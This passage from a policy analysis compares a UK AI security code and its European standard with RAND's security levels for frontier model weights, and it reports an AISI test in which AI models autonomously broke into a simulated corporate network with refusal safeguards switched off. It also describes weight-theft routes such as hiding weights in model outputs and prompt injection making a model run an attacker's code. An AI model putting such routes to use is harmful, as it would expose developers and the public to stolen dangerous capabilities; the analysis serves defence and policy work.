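There is little public experience to test the levels against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. A leak by someone who already has the file is a real danger, but it is weak evidence of whether SL3 would stop a criminal gang.

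RAND also does not put a probability on "likely". Even if the probability were high, an attacker who tried repeatedly could still succeed. For example, if a developer's defences stopped 95% of OC4 operations and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 64%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and defenders learn from the attempts they notice. Even so, a developer should consider how often an attacker might try as well as how strong the attacker is.

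RAND leaves the choice of security level to others. It says the decision depends on what the model can do, whether that threatens national security or competitiveness, and whether people can get similar capabilities elsewhere. It offers its lists of measures as a way to calibrate rather than a standard to certify against. A company could reach the same result with other measures, and one that implements every listed measure may still have a gap.

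### Work on the levels since 2024

Much of the later work concerns SL5, which needs the longest preparation. The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit effort with more than 50 participants, including AI company decision-makers, chip suppliers and national security leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote the Task Force's first standard, an overlay (a set of additions and changes) to the US government's catalogue of controls, NIST SP 800-53.

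The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has 43 controls and aims for security against the strongest states by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because those take years to arrange. A company that has already built an ordinary data centre can't easily turn it into an SL5 one. The SL5 Task Force (2026) wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but doesn't oblige them to switch.

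The target date has hardly moved. In May 2025, Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described the goal as making SL5 possible for American companies by mid-2028. RAND's rough estimate of five years also pointed to 2029. But publishing a standard is much easier than meeting it, and the sealed device for weights still seems to be a research problem. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) listed secure hardware for weights as a research goal and called protection against top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security.

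Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level, which fits RAND's view that companies would probably need help from the national security community.

Researchers are also working on the step from SL3 to SL4. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers an attacker who smuggles weights out by hiding them in a model's ordinary-looking answers. Checking that the model would have produced those answers leaves less room to hide data. This is meant to make covert copying take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

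In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) held a workshop on data centre security, with one session on the SL5 overlay and another called "RAND SL3 Standard". RAND had said in 2024 that its levels were not meant as a standard, so that session's title suggests that at least SL3 is becoming one.

NIST has also published a draft analysis of threats and security gaps in AI data centres, which the law firm Wiley summarises in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards rarely require enough protection against signals leaking from equipment, except in classified settings. It adds that some monitoring methods from ordinary business computing may not handle the volume of data in an AI data centre.

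### Which level the leading developers reach

The most recent public evidence is a *Financial Times* story of 4 December 2026 about security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same range, but *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below SL3.

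Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser and one of the experts RAND consulted for its 2024 report, said developers could do much more and the government should require it.

This is thin evidence for an exact level, because the sources for the ratings are anonymous and Reuters could not verify the story. Anthropic objected that RAND made its assessment without access to the company's internal systems. That is a serious limitation, because outsiders cannot see many SL3 measures, such as who can copy the weights and whether anyone watches the logs. The reviewers could have missed good defences as well as bad ones.

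Faisal writes that, in an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic called sophisticated insiders and state attackers using chains of previously unknown flaws "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, met the bar for stopping them, though it was investing heavily to get there. This is better evidence than the anonymous ratings that the companies fall short of SL4, because a company has little reason to understate its own security in public.

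Less is public about other developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some companies have committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment on security. It projects that securing the hardware supply chain and facilities would take years, even with substantial investment.

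## Where the baseline falls short for frontier weights

A frontier developer can compare the Code with RAND's lists of measures. The table below lists eleven things that weight security depends on, with the Code's closest provision beside each. It assumes a company that trains its own model, serves it to customers and controls the data, so the duties of Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians all apply. The pairing of provisions with levels is the author's inference from the two texts, not an official mapping.

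| Need | What RAND lists, and from which level | Closest provision | Shall or should | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asset inventory | A regular search for stray copies, or a block on making them (SL2) | 5.1 | Shall | Any mention of copies |
| Number of copies | A few central locations (SL3) | 5.2 | Shall track and secure assets | A limit |
| Access control | Multi-factor authentication (SL1), no direct reading of the weights (SL3) | 5.4, 6.1, 6.3 | Shall | Who may read or copy the weights |
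| Outgoing data | Caps on what researchers take out (SL3), then on every connection (SL4) | 6.2 | Shall | Everything except queries through an API |
| Insiders and vetting | Background checks on all staff, repeat screening of those with access (SL3) | 1.1, 1.2, 2.5.1 | Shall train, should encourage reporting | Any check on a person |
| Physical security | Guarded data centres (SL1), two locked entrances or checkpoints (SL3) | None | Neither | All of it |
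| Hardware and suppliers | Review of every supplier (SL2), trusted hardware makers (SL3) | 2.4, 2.7, 7.1 | Shall assess, should check that they follow the Code | Hardware |
| Isolation | Machines with no less secure uses (SL3), physically separate ones (SL4) | 6.3 | Shall | Distance between the weights and the internet |
| Detection | Automatic alerts and spot checks by people (SL3) | 12.1, 12.2 | Shall log, should analyse | A duty to look |
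| Independent testing | An accredited outside firm (SL2) | 9.1, 9.2.1 | Shall test, should use outsiders | A duty to use outsiders, and theft as a scenario |
| Incident response | Someone on call at all hours, reports to law enforcement (SL2) | 5.3, 6.5 | Shall | Theft as a scenario, and a duty to report it |

Physical security is the only row with no provision. The baseline has requirements for the others, but they are usually general versions of what RAND describes.

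### Where the baseline helps

The baseline is most useful for the groundwork. RAND treats control over where copies of the weights are as a precondition for many other defences, and a company can't have that control without the kind of inventory that 5.1 requires. Least privilege, which 6.3 requires in development environments, is an SL1 measure that also applies at every higher level.

In a few places DSIT expects more of everyone than RAND does of a company at SL1. At SL3, RAND introduces limits on how fast one account can query a model, while DSIT gives such limits as its example of the controls any Developer offering an API needs. Under 6.5, a company has to test its incident and recovery plans as well as write them, whereas SL1 requires only that somebody can deal with a rudimentary breach. The vulnerability disclosure policy in 6.4 also resembles the programme for outsiders who find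 flaws that RAND places at SL2.

Provision 2.6, which limits the AI system's permissions, may protect weights better than DSIT intended. A developer that lets its model write code or manage machines inside the company gives it access much like an employee's. RAND's 38 routes to the weights include prompts that make a model run an attacker's code. If the model has only the permissions its task needs, an instruction hidden in a document is much less likely to get it to open a weight file. The provision covers internal systems as well as external ones, and it leaves less to the company's judgement than 5.4.2.

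### The largest gaps

The Code sets no limit on copies, so a company could keep forty copies of its weights, list them all and meet 5.1 and 5.2. It also barely addresses outgoing data. Provision 6.2 concerns what customers can extract by querying the model, which is a slower way to steal it than copying the weights. An ordinary network connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer a 1TB model in about 13 minutes at full speed. One arrangement that RAND suggests for SL3 lets researchers run any code on a machine that returns at most 400KB an hour. At that rate, transferring the same model would take about 285 years. No provision distinguishes between the two connections, although a strict reading of "proportionate" might.

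RAND's experts disagreed about such caps, so DSIT had good reason not to impose them on every company that runs a chatbot. But a cap is one of the few defences that still work after an intruder has got in. A frontier developer can follow the Code without considering one.

To address insider risk, DSIT requires training and recommends, in provision 2.5.1 (5.1.2-5.1), that companies encourage employees to report security risks. Training is useful, since RAND attributes a large part of insider risk to people who make mistakes without meaning harm, but it does little about someone who intends to steal. RAND cites a Motorola software engineer who received a four-year prison sentence for stealing trade secrets. The Code doesn't require employers to check anyone's background, limit how many people can reach the weights, or have a second person approve a copy.

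The word "physical" does not appear in the 72 provisions. At SL3, RAND calls for two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints between any public space and the machines, frequent sweeps for intruders (hourly, for instance) and regular searches for hidden devices. An attacker left alone in an office for a few minutes can plug in a $180 USB cable that gives them full remote control of a computer. Companies that rent space from a large cloud provider get guards and locks anyway, but not because of the Code. Provision 6.6 recommends cloud contracts that support "the above requirements", and none of those concerns a building.

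The supply chain provisions cover software and models. RAND applies the same caution to hardware, and by SL4 it calls for an audit of the code inside every component. It found a particularly large gap in network cards and GPUs (the chips that run most AI models) in 2024. At SL3, RAND also requires any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the developer itself, whereas under 2.7 the supplier should follow the baseline. A developer with SL3 defences and a baseline supplier would satisfy the Code, but attackers could still get in easily through the supplier.

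Nothing in 6.3 requires the weights to be kept off connected machines. At SL3, the machines that hold weights must not also run less secure applications or serve other organisations, as cloud machines commonly do.

RAND's detection measures go well beyond keeping logs. At SL3, the company looks for odd patterns across all its users, because an attacker trying to copy a model through its answers can spread the queries over many fake accounts and keep each one under its limit. RAND also suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights where no employee has any reason to go, so that opening it sets off an alarm, though it admits that many experts think such decoys don't work. At SL4, a program inside the protected area keeps trying to contact the internet, and if it ever succeeds, the company knows the isolation has failed. Any Developer could run the same test in the separate environments it already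 needs under 6.3.

Incident response is the best-covered of the eleven needs, but no provision requires a developer to tell the police or the government that someone has stolen its weights.

### What weight security leaves out

RAND's scale also has gaps, and the Code fills many of them. RAND excluded data poisoning and prompt injection that doesn't lead to running code, and it left the integrity and availability of models to others. So a developer could reach SL4 and still sell a model that somebody had corrupted during training.

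DSIT deals with that risk in several places. Developers have to check and clean incoming data (5.4.1) and record where public training data came from (8.2). DSIT also recommends recording each page's address and collection date (8.2.1), so that the Developer can check whether its data includes pages reported as poisoned. DSIT names prompt injection only in the introduction, but the requirement to withstand adversarial attacks (2.2), the checks on inputs and the limits on permissions are all relevant to it.

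The duties to inform users have no equivalent in RAND's levels either, since they don't make the weights any safer.

The two sets of measures can also conflict. Under 12.3, DSIT recommends monitoring a model's internal states where this could help with security, but RAND's SL3 allows many of the tools for doing so only on an isolated machine. A developer that wants both will have to build monitoring tools that cannot copy the model.

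### Which level a developer can be sure of

If you know only that a developer meets every "shall", which attackers can you assume it would stop? The answers that follow are the author's inference.

On the least demanding reasonable reading, the answer is none with confidence, not even the amateurs of SL1. RAND's overview of SL1 has 26 measures. On a rough count, the "shall" provisions match nine of them:

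- access control for sensitive assets
- an access log
- least privilege
- backup and recovery
- care in choosing outside software
- staff training
- internal security reviews
- basic incident response
- keeping up with security news

The other 17 include encrypted weights, multi-factor authentication, and rules on passwords, firewalls, antivirus software and prompt updates to the company's own computers. Provision 11.1 covers patches that a Developer supplies for its AI system, not those it installs on staff laptops. RAND describes how the 2022 breach at the password manager LastPass started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years. None of the 72 provisions would clearly have prevented the breach.

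In practice, most conforming companies would probably be at about SL1, although the Code doesn't guarantee it. RAND points out that organisations get many protections simply by using modern platforms and cloud providers, and a company that follows an AI security code has probably turned on multi-factor authentication. But RAND calls SL1 insufficient against "all but the most trivial attackers".

On a demanding reading, "proportionate" in 5.4.2 means protection in proportion to the harm that a thief could do to anyone. An assessor who read it this way could insist that a frontier model have encryption, physical security keys, a search for stray copies and a short list of people with access. That covers most of SL2, and a determined assessor could also ask for caps on outgoing data and the background checks of SL3.

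Even then, SL3 is hard to rely on for two reasons. First, DSIT only recommends outside testing (9.2.1) and log analysis (12.2), whereas RAND requires an outside test at SL2 and continuous monitoring at SL3. A developer could reasonably object if an assessor used a general word in 5.4.2 to make compulsory what DSIT had specifically made optional. Second, much of RAND's SL3 covers the whole company, including email links, visitors and the devices of people who never touch a model. Intruders often start there, but calling those controls "protections" for weights is something of a stretch.

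An assessor is unlikely to read 5.4.2 as requiring SL4 or SL5, although protection in proportion to the harm from the most capable models might in principle mean that. Anthropic reportedly said that no frontier developer can yet stop the most sophisticated attackers. If that is right, all of them would fail 5.4.2 on such a reading, and an assessor is unlikely to adopt a reading that nobody can meet. The demanding reading therefore gives good grounds to expect most of SL2 and an arguable case for SL3.

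The leading companies already seem to be at or above that level. Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but stressed that none of this was public. The press reports of December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The Code mostly describes work these companies have already done. It may do more for a newer or smaller developer that has trained a capable model before building a security team.

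### Adding the other UK codes and ISO/IEC 27001

The best defence of the Code is that it should be read with other security documents. DSIT tells readers to treat it as an addendum to its code on software security, and many companies are also certified to ISO/IEC 27001. Repeating rules about passwords and door locks in a document on AI would be odd. If the other documents contain the missing measures, the gaps above are mostly a matter of where the measures are written down.

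DSIT wrote that before the software code existed. The UK government launched its *Software Security Code of Practice* (2025) on 7 May 2025, more than three months after the AI Code. It has 14 principles, and a named senior leader has to gain assurance that the company achieves them. They include following an established secure development framework, understanding what third-party components the software contains, protecting the build environment (where software is compiled and packaged for release) against unauthorised access, and logging changes to it. All 14 apply to a frontier developer that sells access to its model.

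The UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* (2025) is for boards. Directors should set and communicate a risk appetite, and make sure the company has identified its critical information and assesses its suppliers. The code also sets some of the fixed periods that DSIT avoided in the AI Code: formal reporting to the board at least every quarter and a rehearsal of the incident plan at least once a year. The Cyber Essentials scheme, which the government pairs with this code, covers firewalls, secure settings, access control, malware protection and security updates, which are much of what the AI Code lacks at SL1.

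ISO/IEC 27001 has the widest coverage. Its 2022 edition lists 93 controls, including staff screening, physical security, data leak prevention, monitoring and supplier management. The company assesses its own risks, decides which controls it needs and justifies any it leaves out. Outside auditors can certify the result, and the company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers.

| Gap in the AI Code | What the other documents add | What stays open |
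| --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory and copies | The board confirms that the company has identified its critical information | Any limit on copies |
| Access control | Protection of the build environment, general access controls | Permitted staff can still read and copy the file |
| Outgoing data | A control on data leaks | How much may leave |
| Insiders and vetting | Screening of staff | How deep the screening goes, approval by two people |
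| Physical security | Locks, entry controls, monitoring of premises | Who they need to keep out |
| Hardware and suppliers | Checks on software components, assessment of suppliers | Tampered hardware |
| Isolation | A build environment separate from where staff write code | Weights on connected machines |
| Detection | Monitoring of networks and systems | What would count as a theft in progress |
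| Independent testing | Outside audits | An outside attack on the defences |
| Incident response | A yearly rehearsal | Theft as the thing rehearsed |

The defence is partly right. Together, the documents cover nearly every subject in RAND's lists, and they include a full set of controls for physical security, the emptiest row in the first table. With Cyber Essentials included, a developer could be fairly sure of meeting SL1. If it also applied ISO/IEC 27001 carefully to the systems that hold its weights, it would meet much of SL2.

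Under the other documents, the developer still decides how strong each measure has to be. The Cyber Governance Code leaves the risk appetite to the board. Under ISO/IEC 27001, the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and even staff screening is proportional to the risk the company perceives. A developer that left foreign intelligence services out of its threat model for the AI Code would probably also leave them out when applying these documents, which would then give it more controls of the same modest strength.

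An ISO auditor also checks mainly whether the company runs its security as it says it does. This helps catch policies that nobody follows, but it differs from the outside test that RAND requires at SL2, in which people try to break in.

According to a footnote in the January 2026 text of the UK government's *Software Security Code of Practice*, organisations in more sensitive sectors or environments, or with more customers, may need more advanced measures "to protect against more sophisticated threat actors". A frontier developer meets nearly all of these criteria. By the government's own account, then, the code that the AI Code supplements may not be enough for such a company, and the government doesn't say what would be. The glossary also directs vendors to assess "prevalent" cyber threats, whereas a state operation against one developer is rare by definition.

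The defence is also weaker for EN 304 223 than for the Code, because the European Standard leaves out the layered design that DSIT relies on. ETSI dropped the statement that the text is an addendum, presumably because the software code is British, and the standard doesn't require ISO/IEC 27001. A company in France or California that adopts it gets the 72 provisions but no instruction to add either one. Many such companies will hold an ISO certificate anyway because their customers want one.

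### Openly released weights

Much of the criticism above does not apply to developers who publish their weights. DSIT and ETSI both note that some provisions are less applicable to open-source models.

The baseline suits a model with open weights fairly well. Once the weights are public, the risks a developer can still address are poisoned data, flaws in the surrounding software and tampered copies. The Code has provisions on all of these, and companies that build on the model have duties too (7.2 and 7.3).

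The baseline is weakest at release, when 5.4.2 stops applying. Publication is even harder to reverse than theft. RAND argues that developers should decide whether to publish a model based on whether its risks justify controlling access to it. The Code's initial risk assessment (2.1) and pre-release tests (9.1) cover the security of the system, but not what others might do with it. A developer can therefore meet every requirement and still publish weights dangerous enough that they should have been protected from theft.

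A model can also be partly open. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, notes that a developer may publish a base model and then customise it into a closed product. The customised weights are confidential, so 5.4.2 covers them. However, a thief who already has the public version needs only the changes, which can fit in a small file, sometimes less than 1% of the model's size. A cap on outgoing data based on the size of the whole model would let that file through. Here, access control and a short list of people who can read the file matter more than limits on outgoing data.

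### Models that never leave the company

A developer may have a model that only its own staff use, because it is not ready for release or because the company thinks it too dangerous or too valuable to release. This may well be its strongest model. The Code still applies, with employees as the End-users. The main provision that no longer applies is 6.2, since the company offers no API to outsiders. The software code's principles on communicating with customers also no longer apply.

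Losing 6.2 matters little because outsiders can't query the model. Only 5.4.2 and the general provisions still cover weight security, so protection depends almost entirely on how the company interprets "proportionate". Outsiders may not even know the model exists, so customers and journalists are less likely to ask how well the company protects it.

Models used only inside the company should also be the easiest to protect strongly. RAND explains that public models are hard to isolate because customers expect to reach them online at any time. An internal model has no such customers, so the company could keep every copy on machines with no outside connection, much as RAND proposes for training and some research at SL5. Staff would find the model slower to work with, and a company that wants thousands of employees and automated programs to use it all day would not accept that easily. Still,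 a developer that claims its protections are proportionate ought to be able to explain why an unreleased model is on the same network as everything else.

An unreleased model may also contain techniques that competitors have not discovered. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend RAND's scale to this kind of knowledge and note that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. Someone who steals an unreleased model's weights may therefore also learn how to build the next model. Such techniques matter because, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, or roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

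Protecting the knowledge is harder than protecting the file, because the knowledge is in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and it can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The researchers identified 44 routes, and the experts they consulted rated approaches to staff as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. Their main remedy is to divide up the knowledge so that few people have all of it. A company may sensibly choose different levels for its weights and its methods, for instance the fourth level for the weights and the second for the methods.

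The baseline protects knowledge of training methods even less than it protects weights. Provision 5.4 protects "sensitive data, such as training or test data", which could cover a document that describes a new training method, but not an engineer who explains the method to a friend at another company. The lower security levels for this knowledge amount to ordinary good practice, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers might already follow, so a company that applied the Code and ISO/IEC 27001 might get most of the way to the second level. The fourth and fifth levels would require shielded rooms, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel, and some of those measures may need help from the state.

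## Whether to name the attacker, and how to add a level to the baseline

ETSI could close many of these gaps by adding a stricter level for frontier models to EN 304 223 and defining that level by the attacker a company must stop. There are good reasons to do this and some serious objections, and a test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2026 bears on both.

### The case for naming an attacker

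If a company names the attacker it has to stop, it can test whether it has done enough, which it can't do with only a list of measures. For example, if it has to keep a crime syndicate away from its weights, it can hire people with a syndicate's skills to try to steal them. One failed attempt is weak evidence, because another team might have succeeded, but it is better evidence that the measures work together than a completed list is.

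Naming the attacker also ties the level of protection to the stakes, because whoever sets the level has to consider who would want the model and what they could do with it. This settles in advance what "proportionate" means in 5.4.2. A good risk assessment could do the same and would fit the company better, but only if the company counted harm to outsiders, which it has a financial reason not to do.

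The third argument for naming an attacker is that a company could no longer choose a weak threat model. Under 3.1, a developer can leave out foreign intelligence services and still conform. The usual objection is that companies know their attackers better than a standards body does. This is mostly true of banks and shops, which see attempts on their systems every day. It is much less convincing for the theft of weights by a state, because intelligence agencies know more about such operations than the victims do. A standard could set a minimum attacker and let companies add others based on what they know.

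### The case against

Levels are hard to verify because an assessor can't test a system against a real hostile intelligence service. The assessor can imitate some of that service's advantages, such as skill, time and a stolen account, but not a tampered chip or a threat to an engineer's family. So tests can probably give decent evidence up to about SL3. Above that, an assessor has to rely more on inspection and expert judgement.

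Levels also go out of date. RAND set its budgets and scores in 2024, and attackers' tools have improved a lot since then.

The burden on small firms is the strongest objection to putting one high level in the baseline. A mid-size company that adapts a public model to detect fraud can't employ 100 security staff. It would either drop out of the standard or falsely claim to meet its requirements. This objection doesn't apply to a second level that only a few companies have to reach.

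The last objection is that a level can suggest certainty that nobody has. One British example is the Cyber Assessment Framework, the NCSC's scheme for organisations that run essential services. *The Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF)*, by the security company Trend Micro, describes the "Enhanced" version as tailored for organisations facing advanced or state-backed attackers. UK Government guidance is more cautious and states that this version does not assume a system "can or should be entirely impenetrable to an advanced state adversary". A customer who had read only Trend Micro's description could easily expect too much protection.

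A company would reduce this problem if it said that a named team with specified resources tried to take the weights on a specific date and failed, instead of calling itself secure against criminals.

ETSI also has a practical reason not to require protection against the strongest states now. Companies would probably ignore the level, or assessors would soften the test.

### The Zero Energy test

For *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI had three OpenAI models attack a simulated company network without human help. The network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, so it has something in common with a frontier developer's network. AISI and the security company SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing it, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

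In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI describes its simulated network as threat-modelled and reviewed for secure design. AISI had planted a weak route for the models to find in its earlier simulated networks, but did not plant one in this network.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate sections for corporate work, management and research. Its protections included a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated security software on each machine. The models started on a computer with network access but no login details. AISI gave them only a goal, which was to take over the research section by recovering the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of its built-in administrator account.

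| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

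Models have improved very quickly since the spring. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, an easier network that AISI estimated would take human experts 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer".

The result has important limits:

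- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking.
- Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, so the test can't show whether the models would have escaped notice.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network and skip the step of breaking in from outside.
- A Windows feature that protects stored login details was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.
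- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. That gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.
- The goal was one administrator's password hash, which is not the same as copying a huge file out of the company.

But AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve its performance. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a skilled human attacker.

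The router mistake is less reassuring than it looks for a company worried about its model weights, because an attacker who has bribed an employee or stolen a password also starts inside the network. The most important limit is that there were no defenders, who could have cut off the attack if they had noticed it.

### What cheap, skilled attacks do to a fixed level

RAND's attacker classes bundle skill, time and money. The $1,000 budget of OC1, the weakest class, would pay for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra, and a median run takes less than a day. A crime syndicate's $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000. An attacker's budget is therefore a much worse guide to their skill than it was in 2024.

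An amateur still can't simply buy what AISI tested, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users. But those safeguards matter less once a model with published weights reaches the same skill, since anyone can remove that model's safeguards. AISI estimated that in 2025 such models trailed the best closed ones in cyber attacks by six to ten months. By mid-2026 the gap had shrunk to about four months, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI warned that this did not show whether open models would repeat the jumps of spring 2026. Even so, a developer that plans to keep a model secret for a year should assume that amateurs will have much better tools by then.

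Some of RAND's measures will become outdated sooner than others. Its experts scored the routes to the weights with human attackers in mind, so the scores for weak attackers breaking into software are probably too low now. AI helps much less with bribing an engineer, walking into a data centre or tampering with a chip. Limits on outgoing data should also remain fairly effective. A model that controls the whole network still can't send a 1TB file quickly through a connection with very low physical capacity, though it may find a connection that nobody thought to limit.

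A level can therefore keep its name while its measures change. "Stop a crime syndicate" is as sensible a goal as it was in 2024, but the syndicate now has AI tools, so the requirement needs a date and a statement that the attacker has those tools.

### What they do to a fixed baseline

The same developments strengthen the case for a baseline. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC reports more AI-assisted attacks since September but says that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Attackers combine freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones, so they can try many more targets for the same money.

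Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, gave a similar warning about vulnerabilities that organisations had "tolerated for far too long" (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). At that point, experts had not seen exploitation rise as much as the number of flaws being found. If most attackers are using AI to find old mistakes faster, a short list of basic measures that everyone adopts will stop more attacks than it used to.

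Zero Energy shows the limit of that argument. GPT-6.2 Astra got through the defences every time, even though Zero Energy's builders had done threat modelling and a security design review and had separated its environments, all of which the Code requires in some form. They had also installed automated security software, which the Code does not require.

The network lacked a team to watch it and respond. The Code leaves the same gap, because it only recommends analysing logs and sets no time limit for doing so. A company that reads its logs once a week could find out about a 15-hour attack days after it ended.

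A baseline can also go out of date without anyone noticing. A company has to revisit its threat model when it changes its own system, but not when attackers become much more capable. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), its response to AISI's result, the NCSC wrote that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". A company could ignore that and still fully conform to the baseline. The objection that levels go out of date therefore applies to the baseline too, and a level at least describes an attacker that people can compare with real ones.

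### Four schemes and how they treat attackers

Cyber Essentials mentions attackers only in its stated purpose, which is to stop the most common attacks from the internet. Every certified organisation has the same five kinds of control. A higher tier, Cyber Essentials Plus, keeps the same controls and the same attacker but provides better evidence, because an outside assessor tests the controls. ETSI could do the same whatever it decides about attackers, for example by offering a tested version of today's baseline.

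The NCSC's *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0* goes further, because the NCSC says an oversight body can set a target according to the category of attack an organisation should withstand. It gives "basic capability" and "moderate capability" attacks as examples. The framework has 14 principles that break down into 41 outcomes, and an assessor judges each outcome as achieved, not achieved or, in some cases, partially achieved. The target, called a profile, is the set of results the organisation has to reach.

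One of the 41 outcomes concerns risk assessment, and it is stricter than the Code's provision 3.1 in three ways. An organisation normally fails it if its assessments are "not based on a clearly defined set of threat assumptions", or if it applies measures from a catalogue without considering what they contribute to its security. To achieve the outcome even partially, it has to reassess its risks after significant events, and the NCSC's examples of these include a change in the threat. Computer Weekly reported that the current version also has a new section on understanding attackers' methods and motivations. DSIT had removed that subject from the Code's requirements.

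In government, the framework has a baseline profile and an enhanced one for organisations that face a higher threat, for example because they host critical infrastructure, hold sets of personal data or perform national security functions. Each organisation assesses itself, and independent reviewers then check its answers. The UK Government's *GovAssure format example Independent Assurance Review Report* (2026) shows such a review for an invented ministry, with findings on each outcome and a table of risks and recommendations.

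This would be a good model for frontier developers, except that the framework protects essential services and its risk assessments focus on harm to those services. But a company whose weights are stolen can carry on serving customers as before. The NCSC allows extra outcomes for particular sectors, so someone could write one for protecting weights.

The second problem is that the NCSC leaves each sector's oversight body to decide what is "appropriate and proportionate". No British body has that job for frontier AI, because the promised law was never passed.

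The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, from July 2025, comes closest to a frontier level. Companies that sign it must write a "Security Goal" naming the attackers their measures are meant to stop, taking into account what their models can do now and are likely to do later. The goal must include insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any others the company expects.

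artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises the rest. Companies adopt a list of security measures from an appendix, and can replace most of them if they show that the alternative protects equally well. Before releasing a model, they send the EU's AI Office a report that describes the goal, the measures and how the measures achieve it. The protections last until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

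The EU code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply with the AI Act. A company could still argue that it doesn't expect a hostile state to attack it, so it partly chooses the strongest attacker it has to defend against. Unlike under the UK Code, an official gets to read that argument.

The fourth scheme, NIST's overlays, starts from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of controls. NIST sorts these controls into low, moderate and high baselines according to the harm a breach would do. In August 2025 it proposed overlays for AI, divided by situation rather than by attacker. The situations include using generative AI, running AI agents and developing models. The SL5 Task Force used the same format for its standard but named an attacker, the strongest states, so an overlay can name an attacker or leave it out.

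| Scheme | How it refers to attackers | Who picks them | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber Essentials | Common internet attacks, for everyone | The scheme | Outside assessor at the Plus tier |
| Cyber Assessment Framework | Targets can follow a category of attack | An oversight body | The organisation, a regulator or outside reviewers |
| EU code | A written Security Goal | Mostly the company, above a minimum | The EU's AI Office reads the report |
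| NIST's AI overlays | Not the basis for choosing controls | – | Depends on who adopts them |
| EN 304 223 | Left to each company's threat model | The company | No agreed method yet |

### Adding a frontier level to EN 304 223

ETSI could use the procedure below to write an official second level. A government department, a large customer or a developer could also use it to write additional requirements for a contract or an internal policy. The procedure leaves the 72 provisions in place for everyone else.

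**The added level should specify which models it covers.** The EU code usefully leaves out any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief gains little from stealing a model weaker than one they can download for free. The limit also rises automatically as open models improve, and it exempts nearly all small firms.

The rule can miss a model that is mediocre overall but unusually good at something dangerous. It would be safer to cover any private model that outperforms every downloadable model, either overall or in a dangerous skill such as hacking. The level should also cover models that only the company's own staff use.

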